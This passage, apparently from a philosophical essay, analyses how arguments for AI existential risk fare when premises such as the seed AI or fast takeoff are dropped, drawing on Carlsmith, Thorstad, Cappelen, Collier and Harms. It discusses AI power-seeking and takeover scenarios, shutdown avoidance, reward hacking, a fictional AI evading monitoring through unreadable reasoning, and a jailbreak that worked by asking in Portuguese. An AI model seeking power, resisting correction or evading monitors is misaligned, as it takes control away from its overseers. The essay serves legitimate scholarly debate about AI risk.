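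People who have had to give up a mechanism like to compare themselves to Wegener. The comparison helps them only if they have evidence that, like the traces of ice, would be just as good if no one had ever thought of the mechanism. Wegener is also a biased example, because he is famous for having been right, and few people remember those who kept a theory after losing its mechanism and were wrong.

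### Marxism after the Russian Revolution

Popper gave later Marxism as an example of a theory that became safer by predicting less. Marx had expected socialist revolution to grow out of advanced capitalism, as industry developed and workers' conditions worsened. But the revolution of 1917 took place in Russia, which was still mostly agricultural, and workers in the industrial countries became better off. Popper thought Marx's original theory was testable and had failed the test. In his view, Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them fit each other, which made the theory impossible to refute.

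For example, a Marxist might claim that revolution will come first in the most industrialised countries, then claim after 1917 that it will come wherever conditions are ripe. If the only sign of ripe conditions is that a revolution occurs, the second claim would have been true whatever had happened in Russia, Britain or Germany.

Defenders reply that some Marxists revised the theory before the event and risked being wrong. In 1906 Leon Trotsky argued that workers might take power in Russia before they did in more advanced countries, partly because the Russian middle class was too weak to lead its own revolution. The sociologist Michael Burawoy has used this forecast to argue that Marxism can develop as a progressive research programme. Trotsky also thought that a workers' government in Russia could not survive for long without help from revolutions in western Europe. Those revolutions failed,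 but the Soviet government lasted until 1991. His version of Marxism got one forecast right and another wrong, so it did rule some outcomes out.

Popper's criticism therefore applies to the imaginary Marxist but not to Trotsky, although both gave up the same detail. A critic has to judge each revision separately, not the whole tradition at once.

### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions to ask when someone drops a detail from an argument:

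1. *Necessity:* Did the original argument need the detail? Remove it, and see whether any step fails.
2. *Support:* Does the conclusion still follow from what is left, and as strongly as before?
3. *Content:* Does the new version still rule anything out?
4. *Openness:* Did the arguer announce the change and adjust the conclusion to fit?

Chappell's tests depend on what the arguer would be satisfied with, but a reader can apply the first three tests here without knowing anything about the arguer.

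The test of content requires judgment, since any move to a more abstract premise gives up some content to gain probability. The premise must keep enough content to serve its purpose. Stanford criticises the philosopher Jarrett Leplin for leaving too little. Leplin argues that a theory that successfully predicts enough new kinds of fact must be partly true, but he declines to say how much success implies how much truth. Stanford points out that almost any theory is partly true in this sense, including creationist biology, which divides organisms into nearly the same species as modern biology does.

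Someone can acknowledge a change of position without apologizing for it. The teacher in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* has to correct one step of a proof twice, and could have claimed to have meant the final version all along, but refuses because "intellectual honesty prevents me from making surreptitious changes in my position". Acknowledging the change lets other people check whether the conclusion needs to change too.

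### When the tests disagree

The French mathematician Louis Poinsot made a defensible change without telling his readers. In 1809 he pointed out that the formula for polyhedra, corners − edges + faces = 2, fails for certain star-shaped solids. One of them has 12 corners, 30 edges and 12 faces if each five-pointed star counts as a single face, so the total is −6. In 1858 he wrote that the formula was true for all polyhedra, including star-shaped ones. He had started to count the triangular points of the stars as separate faces, which gives 32 corners, 90 edges and 60 faces, and a total of 2. For this solid, the new conclusion does follow from the new way of counting. But the only clue that Poinsot had changed his mind was a casual remark about triangular faces at the start of the paper. Lakatos suspects that Poinsot had no better option, because scientific tradition offered no accepted way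 to announce such a reversal.

Convexity is a harder case, because a change can pass the test of necessity and still fail the test of support. Suppose Beta learns that the proof does not need convexity, and so shortens "all convex polyhedra" to "all polyhedra". The proof still needs a solid that can be stretched flat after losing a face, and whose faces are each divided in two by any diagonal. The word "convex" guaranteed both properties. Without it, the theorem also covers the picture frame, which makes the theorem false.

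The seed AI may have played the same part in the argument for AI risk. Its sudden rise guaranteed that it would have no close rivals and that there would be no time to learn from weaker versions, and Adamczewski found that Bostrom's conclusion relied on both. The seed AI can look as dispensable as convexity because few of the argument's steps mention how the AI came to exist. But a writer who replaces it with "some powerful AI" has to find another reason to expect those two conditions, or show that the catastrophe would happen without them.

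## Whether the abstract premises support the original conclusion

A writer who gives up the seed AI premise can still hold that powerful AI may pursue unintended goals, but needs several more premises to conclude that human extinction is likely. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad imagines an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. This AI is misaligned because nobody intended its goal, but it is hard to see why it would kill anyone.

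### What has to be added

First, the goal must be persistent and far-reaching. An AI whose only goal is to answer the current question gains nothing from controlling the world next year. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI whose only interest is obscure mathematics, which it can study without interfering with anyone. Bostrom's theorem-proving AI had a similar goal but still sought money for more computers, so much depends on whether the AI aims to prove *some* theorems or as many as possible.

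The goal must also favour taking power even after the AI has weighed everything else it cares about. The AI must be able to take power, and people must fail both to correct it beforehand and to stop it afterwards. Finally, people must die as a result, since an AI that took control could leave them alive, perhaps in what Cappelen and colleagues compare to a wildlife refuge.

Each added premise makes the argument more concrete by the entailment test, but some commit the writer to much more than others. The premise that AI could take power can stay fairly abstract, since it could be true of one brilliant system or of millions of ordinary ones working together. The premise that the AI has a persistent, far-reaching goal is more specific, because it implies a system that plans over long periods. Whether that goal favours power depends on how training forms goals, so the writer needs a premise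 about that mechanism.

An argument that correction will fail needs a premise about how events will unfold. Earlier arguments assumed a seed AI that rose too fast for anyone to react. Without that assumption, a writer could suppose that AI systems hide their goals, that competing companies ignore the warnings, or that people get only one try, which critics dispute. The writer could also claim that one of these will happen without choosing which, but would still have to say how likely that is.

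### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report states most of these additions explicitly and assigns a probability to each. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
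|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
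| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5 percent in 2021. He raised his estimate to more than 10 percent the following year. Changing one premise's probability can be enough for such a revision. Raising the third from 40 to 80 percent would make the product 10.3 percent.

The table includes no seed AI or sudden jump, so fairly abstract premises can support a risk that most people would consider alarming, but they don't make catastrophe likely. The six probabilities would have to average about 89 percent for their product to reach 50 percent, and about 98 percent for it to reach 90 percent. MIRI's position is roughly 90 percent, although its estimate has no 2070 deadline and assumes that governments fail to act.

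Even the last premise is open to dispute. Thorstad notes that some philosophers deny that a future without people would be a catastrophe, for example because they think creating happy people does not make the world better. Also, Carlsmith's conclusion is about disempowerment, which need not mean extinction.

### Changing "will" to "may"

Suppose someone weakens the fourth premise to "some misaligned systems *may* seek power". Almost everyone could accept this, but the figure of 65 percent no longer applies, because it was the chance that some systems *will* seek power. The other five probabilities multiply to 7.9 percent, so the overall risk is

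7.9 percent × p,

where p is the chance that some systems do seek power. The word "may" does not give p a value. The product is therefore undefined, and could be anything from almost zero to 7.9 percent.

The calculation requires the probability that power-seeking *happens*, so it would be a mistake to put in 100 percent because it seems certain that the systems *may* seek power. Doing so would raise the risk to 7.9 percent, but weakening a premise can't make a conclusion more probable.

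Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses advocates of making this kind of slide with the orthogonality thesis. In Cooper's account, the motte is that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily be friendly. The "inner bailey" is that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly one, so caution is wise. The "outer bailey" is that intelligence and motives have almost no connection, so alignment is extremely unlikely.

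Bostrom's thesis supports only the motte. Cooper finds the inner bailey plausible, but thinks that confusing it with the outer one may have led people to give AI work too high a priority. The researcher Stuart Armstrong's wording of the thesis makes the two baileys easy to confuse. Armstrong apparently meant that few combinations of high intelligence and motive are impossible, but Cooper thinks his words more naturally suggest that all combinations are about equally likely.

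### How much power an AI would want

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises rely heavily on instrumental convergence. If it holds, it would also be hard for developers to find useful goals that give an AI no reason to seek power. Thorstad distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it, and also identifies a much stronger claim, *catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

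Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Very few people seek power over the world, and most would not want it even if they could have it.

Several writers define instrumental convergence only as the claim that power would be useful. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, catastrophic goal pursuit, because an AI that wanted a moderate amount of power would not disempower humanity. He then examines two common defences of that claim.

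One defence is that people will deploy many misaligned systems, and that misaligned systems are likely to seek catastrophic amounts of power. The AI that overvalues green tea is misaligned too, so the second claim is plausible only if "misaligned" means something much worse. The AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it would let this happen.

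Supporters point to real cases in which training went wrong. A program rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which people ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs.

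Thorstad replies that the real cases mostly involve very simple systems, which did not understand what their designers wanted. Language models do understand this. When he gave Russell's task to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence against the idea that an advanced AI would take every instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do with real power, because the model was only describing an imaginary choice. People who fear superintelligence generally expect it to understand human morality but doubt that it would care. But Thorstad is right that putting a bucket over a program's head is very different from being willing to disempower humanity. Supporters have to explain why the failures would become so much worse as AI systems understood more.

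The other defence rests on theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 about agents that move between states and receive a reward in each one. Roughly, they showed that for most ways of assigning the rewards, an agent does at least as well by keeping its options open. As a simplified example, suppose an AI can either shut down or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever one has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 the AI does better by staying on.

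Thorstad raises three objections. The first is that the theorems are about the wrong premise. They might explain why people couldn't switch off an AI that was trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. As the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued, taking power from people might even reduce an AI's options, because it could leave the AI fewer agents to interact with.

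Thorstad's second objection is that the danger might be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 12 states and the room still had three, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 12 out of 15 cases. By the same reasoning, most AI systems would then choose to count sheep forever. Supporters could reply that an intelligent AI would see that all these states are much the same. But then the number of states behind each door is a poor guide to what an AI will choose, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

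The last objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will act on its actual values from how it would act if they were shuffled. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would rob her if those preferences were reversed, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but his good behaviour isn't luck. Training an AI, like bringing up a child, doesn't assign values at random. Garfinkel made a similar point with the aeroplane windows, and Turner's model doesn't include a training process that could answer it.

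These objections show that the two defences don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit, though it could still be true. Thorstad may also be asking for more than Carlsmith needs, since Carlsmith's fourth premise is about *some* misaligned systems, not a wide range of them. If companies deploy thousands of different systems, a few with extreme goals might be enough. But those few would have to defeat the other systems as well as people, which makes the fifth premise harder to support. This problem didn't arise in the old story, because a seed AI that gained power suddenly would have had no serious rivals.

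Many writers have presented the argument from power-seeking as assuming very little about what AI will be like. Thorstad agrees with Gallow that dangerous power-seeking does not follow from so little. He thinks a better argument would need assumptions about how a system works, how well it can learn values, and how people train it. Each added assumption of this kind makes the argument rely more on concrete premises again.

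### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

The argument can also fail if its premises use the same word in different senses. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) state the case as two premises, the claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control and the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each.

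Critics say the argument equivocates on "intelligence", which is a different charge from motte-and-bailey. In the first premise, they argue, the word means *general* intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities taken much further. In the second, it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

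Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to think it pointless, and a mind that far surpassed ours should be capable of the same thought. If both are instead about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero are already far better than people at chess and Go, but they have no information about the world outside the board, and it isn't clear how getting better at the game would give them any.

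MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers a similar accusation by distinguishing vague terms from equivocal ones. It accepts that the best arguments use some vague terms, but holds that the debate changes little if people avoid phrases like "general intelligence". Müller and Cannon's objection is not only about language, because it still applies when the argument never mentions intelligence. If the argument is instead about AI systems that can outwit people in business, science and war, a critic can still ask whether such systems would also be able to reconsider their goals.

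The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but it would need some standard for comparing them. If its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible and it considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would still have the old goal while deciding. It would therefore choose the goal that would lead to more paperclips, which would normally be the one it already had. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it changed its goal, and promised it a mountain of them if it did.

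Müller and Cannon also complain that advocates readily suppose an AI built to win at Go could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström replies that the AI could consider the second thought, but if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins" for this AI, it would reject the thought as false. He acknowledges that this reply is less secure if moral truths are objective, because an intelligent AI might then discover them and change its goal.

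Häggström's defence works for an AI that judges every option by one fixed goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent AI couldn't see beyond paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show which kind of AI people are likely to build. The defence relies on the premise that the AI is a utility maximiser, which most recent versions of the argument leave out.

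Supporters can repair the argument by claiming only that some very capable systems might not improve their goals in time, rather than that a superintelligent AI would never do so. Some people, after all, pursue terrible goals all their lives despite having general intelligence. This weaker claim removes the equivocation without requiring a perfect maximiser, but it leaves open how likely such a system is.

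### Asking sceptics how humanity survives

So far, the burden of proof has been on those who predict a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues try to move it to the other side. Their two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They do not choose between weapons, a virus, gradual economic change or any other means of destruction. Instead, they ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to explain how humanity survives, and they identify four main "survival stories":

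- *Technical plateau:* the science is too difficult, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment:* powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy people.
- *Oversight:* people reliably detect and disable any systems that do have such goals.

Each story has its own difficulty. AI has improved quickly, and companies are investing huge amounts of money and talent in it. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country and company could gain by continuing to develop AI. Powerful AI systems might compete with people for scarce resources, or resist attempts to control them. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

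The strongest case for arguing abstractly is that an abstract argument can cover every route to catastrophe at once. A critic can refute a detailed catastrophe story by finding one step that fails, but other routes remain open. To answer Cappelen and colleagues' argument, the critic has to give a reason to think that at least one barrier will hold.

They then calculate the chance of destruction implied by the beliefs of several imaginary people. This table shows the probability of each survival story if the stories to its left have failed.

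| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan, for example, should put the chance that all four stories fail at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent. Even someone who sees an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus occurs must be at least 75 percent confident in alignment or oversight to bring the risk down to 5 percent.

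This is a good argument against people who are sure that AI is safe, but a sceptic doesn't have to be sure of any particular story. The moderate optimist gives each story only a 50 percent chance of being true and still puts humanity's chance of survival at almost 94 percent. Only the pessimist thinks destruction is more likely than not. The argument supports taking the risk seriously, but its second premise, that extremely powerful AI *will* destroy humanity, needs much more support than this.

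Moving the burden of proof doesn't change the arithmetic either. Carlsmith's figures, which roughly fit the same table, are 35 percent for technical plateau, 20 percent for cultural plateau, 74 percent for alignment and 60 percent for oversight. Someone who finds these numbers reasonable will get a 5.4 percent chance that all four fail, whether they set out to explain a catastrophe or survival.

The time frame matters more. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and one of their main objections to oversight is that small risks add up. If the chance of destruction were 0.1 percent every year, the cumulative chance would be about 4 percent by 2070 but 95 percent after 3,000 years. "AI will probably destroy humanity" could then be true even if nearly everyone who expected it to happen this century was wrong. Cappelen and colleagues also count near-extinction and a severe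 loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their conclusion covers more than extinction.

Their argument is abstract in form, but the evidence for its second premise is often concrete. They expect companies to build AI workers that serve one company against its rivals, and so to train systems for conflict with some people. They also doubt that developers can solve alignment by training models to give the answers that human raters prefer. If companies found a much better method, the wording of both premises would stay the same, but the second would have less support.

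### Alice and Bob

People who accept the general argument can still disagree about what to do, because the survival stories call for different and sometimes opposite actions. Someone relying on oversight should want to prevent every accident, while someone hoping for a ban might think a moderate accident would persuade governments to act. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They suggest preparing to use any accident to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

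One reader of Clarke's post on general and specific arguments described a conversation in which this gap causes a problem. Alice, who works on AI safety, tells Bob that people may well build human-level AI in the next century and that it would have a huge impact, so it is important to deal with it now. Bob agrees, thinking of AI that discriminates against people of colour, and of armies forced to adopt AI because their rivals have, which would make wars far more destructive. When Bob asks how he can help, Alice tells him to work on training AI with human feedback so that it doesn't pursue unintended goals, and he does.

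The reader objected that Alice had tricked Bob into working on human feedback instead of convincing him to do it. Given his reasons, Bob should perhaps have campaigned against military AI. The reader compared the conversation to a motte-and-bailey, with "AI will be a huge deal, so we should influence it" as the motte and "you should work on human feedback" as the bailey. The comparison doesn't fit well, because nobody challenges Alice and she never retreats to the motte. The reader also said that Alice explained why Bob should care about one problem and then told him how to work on another, which is a better description. Even if everything she said about AI's impact was true, it doesn't support her recommendation.

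Clarke agreed that someone convinced by a specific problem should work on it. To convince Bob, Alice would have had to tell him why she expected AI to pursue unintended goals, why that was more urgent than military AI, and how human feedback would help.

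## Recursive self-improvement as a test case

Recursive self-improvement was the most distinctive concrete premise in the early argument for AI risk. Yudkowsky made it prominent, later restated it in more general terms, and by 2025 said his argument did not need a fast takeoff. A year later, there was evidence that part of the premise was coming true.

### From seed AI to "capability gain"

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky describes a loop in which an AI that becomes smarter also gets better at "writing the internal cognitive functions of an AI", so it can rewrite its own functions and become smarter again. People also use knowledge to gain more knowledge, but with much the same brains their ancestors had ten thousand years ago. In the debate with Hanson that year, Yudkowsky expected the AI's rise to take weeks or hours, not years or decades.

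The premise supported several conclusions. It explained how a harmless machine could become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone reacted. Adamczewski found that in Bostrom's version it also explained why the AI would have no serious rivals and why people would have no chance to learn by trial and error. Collier adds that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected rapid self-improvement to warp an AI's values. Harms disputes this and remembers a different argument, that nobody knew how to write down the right values in the first place.

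Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned part of the premise into open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". These returns are the further improvements that an AI gets by using its existing ability to do more AI research. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each later one of the same size takes half as long as the one before. However many improvements follow, they will all fit into

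12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

If each improvement instead takes 10 percent longer than the last, the AI is still recursively improving itself, but progress slows down rather than exploding as in the first case.

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In a reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky agreed that Chollet's description of a seed AI was "more or less what I meant" when he coined the term. But he now preferred to ask about "capability gain", which is how an AI's power grows with more resources and further optimisation, and he called self-improvement "only one input" to that question. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go in three days without being anything like a seed AI.

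By the entailment test, this is a move to a more abstract premise, because a seed AI that took off would gain capability rapidly, but capability could also rise rapidly in other ways. Yudkowsky announced the change and gave a reason for it, although a program that plays one board game is limited evidence about AI in general.

In the same reply, Yudkowsky objected to making the premise too broad. Chollet had argued that recursive self-improvement is common and harmless. He gave the examples of robots building better robots and investors using their profits to make more money, and said that bottlenecks elsewhere keep such processes from exploding. Yudkowsky answered that the world is full of self-improvement if any positive feedback loop counts, but that some loops run much faster than others, such as the one in a nuclear bomb, where neutrons release more neutrons.

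Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks matter. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. In 2021 he still held his stronger prediction that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would improve itself to superintelligence, though he was less sure about weaker systems.

### Collier and Harms on takeoff

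Collier has revised her review since Harms answered it. In the version Harms quotes, she calls the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the current version, she refers to fast takeoff instead and calls it a key part of earlier versions of MIRI's case. In both versions of the review, she complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give the idea two sentences in their introduction and barely defend it.

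Collier thinks the premise of recursive self-improvement badly needs a defence, because AI has improved quickly but fairly predictably. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent plenty of time there.

Collier's main criticism concerns the book's claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", which Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain why existing plans for safe AI will fail. She thinks the claim assumes that superintelligence will be so different from present AI that people can't learn anything about it by studying present AI. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, she expects people to get more than one shot.

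In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms finds that none of the book's central claims depends on a fast takeoff. These claims are that superintelligence is possible, that developers don't know how to give it the right values, that training won't reliably make it kind, and that power would help it achieve almost any goal. In the book's takeover story, nothing like an intelligence explosion happens until the AI already controls the planet. Harms adds that several AIs could take off in parallel, so even an intelligence explosion would not have to produce a single ruler.

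To explain the remaining claim, that there is only one shot, Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have noticed too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they still have only one attempt because a failure would kill everyone.

Harms agrees that slower progress would help, and compares it to a video game in which the player fights weak enemies before facing the final one. Fighting the weak enemies is useful practice, but losing to one doesn't count as an attempt at the final fight. Similarly, if a weak AI tries to take over the world and fails, people learn something, but they still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

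Clara Collier replied in the comments that "foom" was inaccurate and the most extreme of several wordings she had considered. She kept the claim that the book's case requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and the systems before it. By the entailment test, she too had replaced a concrete premise with a more abstract one, since an explosion is only one kind of discontinuity. Like Ana in the bus example, she admitted the mistake and gave up the stronger claim.

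She also objected to Harms's definition of the danger as a misaligned superintelligence *capable of taking over the world*. An AI that fits this description can take over by definition. In Collier's view, AI systems could exceed human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to defeat humanity. For example, an AI trying to engineer a virus might need many slow laboratory experiments, however intelligent it was. Whether it could take over would also depend on how people responded, including people working with other AI systems.

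### Whether the book's AI makes a sudden jump

In the takeover story, engineers at the fictional company Galvanic leave Sable, the AI they are training, to think for sixteen hours one night. Collier takes this as a clear discontinuity, because Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape. In her reading, it realises for the first time that it wants new skills, finds a way to change itself during training, and begins to think in a language its makers can't read.

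One commenter answered with passages from the book. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Sable's thoughts are not really unprecedented, since AI models in 2024 were already thinking about how to avoid retraining. Sable's engineers also designed it to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, a technique called "neuralese". Three technical advances make Sable more capable, and the commenter thinks real AI companies have made about as many between model generations. The commenter considers the story somewhat more abrupt than current trends suggest, but not magical.

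Collier accepted that the engineers had introduced neuralese. But she pointed out that Sable's concepts later become so unlike human ones that its thoughts end up in "something of a different language". Another commenter agreed that this supports her argument just as well, because Sable's abilities jump and Galvanic's monitoring tools fail at the same time. The commenter also suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that monitoring can fail without any jump in ability. For example, if an AI started using sarcasm, an overseer with no sense of humour might not notice that the meaning of its thoughts had changed.

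Earlier, when she listed Sable's new abilities, Collier had asked why lessons from previous models wouldn't help to contain Sable if its behaviour is only a more intense form of theirs.

Her opponent replied that safeguards have often failed in new conditions. In an example from the book, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier responded that safeguards have also often worked. She thinks that when Yudkowsky and Soares contrast an AI's "deep" capabilities with people's "shallow" tricks, they have only chosen adjectives that make failure sound inevitable.

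The two sides disagree partly because a steady rise can have a sudden effect. A river that rises one centimetre an hour may flood a town all at once when it reaches the top of the levee. Similarly, an AI might improve steadily until it could take over. The takeover could then come as a surprise, but earlier experience could still be useful, just as engineers can learn from measuring a river that later floods.

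Yudkowsky and Soares need a change in how the AI thinks, such as Sable's new concepts, to make earlier experience useless. Collier is therefore right that the story relies on a jump, although the jump is smaller than she first described and quite unlike the rise of a seed AI.

### One try, with or without practice

Another commenter rejected the idea of a decisive AI, using genetic engineering as an analogy. If people gradually improved their descendants' genes, the descendants might eventually surpass ordinary humans at everything and come to run most companies and governments. But there would be no single "superhuman" whose birth decided the outcome. The commenter likewise expects AI systems to take on more control gradually, while developers release imperfect versions, see what goes wrong and correct the next ones.

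The reply was that "one try" refers to the first "sufficiently critical try", meaning the first AI powerful enough that people would lose control if it were misaligned. Such an AI could exist even if progress were slow. A gradualist can argue that it never will exist because the rest of the world will always be able to contain a failure, or accept that there will be one critical try but argue that earlier AI systems will help people become good enough at alignment to succeed.

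A third participant thought that gradual change could be dangerous in itself. The economy becomes more dependent on AI each year and stopping becomes more expensive, so people may pass the point of no return long before any takeover, without any warning that they are about to do so.

Paul Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who quotes Christiano, thinks the period just before superintelligence is the crucial one. In his view, people could align or control a slightly weaker AI, use it to help with the next one, and so on.

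Suppose, for illustration, that people get only one critical try, and that their chance of success is 5 percent without relevant practice and 60 percent after ten years of it. Harms's asteroid example shows that slow progress would not give them a second try, but it doesn't show that their chances would be as bad as under fast progress.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris complains that his opponents in arguments about the book "constantly vacillate" between saying that something is true and saying that it would be true *even if AI improved gradually*. For example, someone might claim that weaker models would give no useful warning even in a gradual world, and then defend this by predicting a sudden jump. His complaint closely resembles Shackel's account of a motte-and-bailey doctrine. But he was describing several people in one discussion, and people who defend different claims may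 each be consistent.

### What each conclusion needs

The tests of necessity, support, content and openness give different results for different conclusions, so whether the premise was "load-bearing" has no single answer.

The modest conclusion that AI could become dangerous does not need rapid self-improvement. Without that premise, the others support the conclusion almost as well, as long as slower routes to powerful AI are reasonably plausible. Defenders did not invent this answer after the premise lost favor, since Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter already described a catastrophe without a sudden jump. He also said openly in 2017 that he had come to see self-improvement as one factor among several. But "some AI could become dangerous at some time" rules out very little unless a writer specifies what kind of AI and roughly when.

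The claim that humanity gets one try doesn't require a fast takeoff if it means only that the first critical failure would be permanent. If it also means that people will face the critical AI without useful experience, a writer who gives up the fast takeoff needs another reason to expect that. Sable's new concepts could be that reason, but they come from a story, and the failure of a few real safeguards in another language is modest evidence that all safeguards will fail.

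The narrow reading also risks becoming true by definition. If people catch a misaligned AI and shut it down, a defender can say that this was evidently not the critical try, because people kept control. To avoid this, the defender would have to specify in advance what an AI must be able to do for a failure to be critical.

The record on openness is mixed. Harms readily acknowledges that MIRI has often talked about an intelligence explosion, but also says that one of the most useful things to take from the book is that the core arguments don't need one. If a MIRI researcher could still learn this in 2025, outsiders could hardly have known it from the institute's 2010 paper, in which Yudkowsky and colleagues defined the catastrophe as the result of an intelligence explosion.

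The premise matters most to the conclusion that doom is nearly certain. An AI that rose from harmless to unbeatable in a week would leave people no time to learn from it, build rivals to it or pass laws about it. If the rise takes years, each of these is a separate chance of survival, and anyone nearly certain of doom has to show that the combined chance is small. Collier says she would have agreed with a book arguing that the risk is unacceptably high. Harms still thinks catastrophe is the likeliest outcome, but agrees with her that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain".

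Demoting fast takeoff has therefore left the strongest conclusion without enough support. This is a serious fault, but it isn't a motte-and-bailey. When critics attacked the premise, Yudkowsky kept the strong conclusion instead of retreating to a weaker one, and denied that it had ever needed the premise.

### AI research in 2026

The most detailed evidence of AI speeding up its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration,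 although other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. METR's main measure, which combines many benchmarks, gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at AI's share.

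AI capabilities can also accelerate for reasons other than self-improvement. The research group Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress and found a speed-up in three. The speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A better training method, like the one used for reasoning models, can speed up progress even if people invent it without help from AI.

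An overall doubling may require AI to help researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only the software side speeds up, it has to run about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power stays the same, doubling the speed takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times as much.
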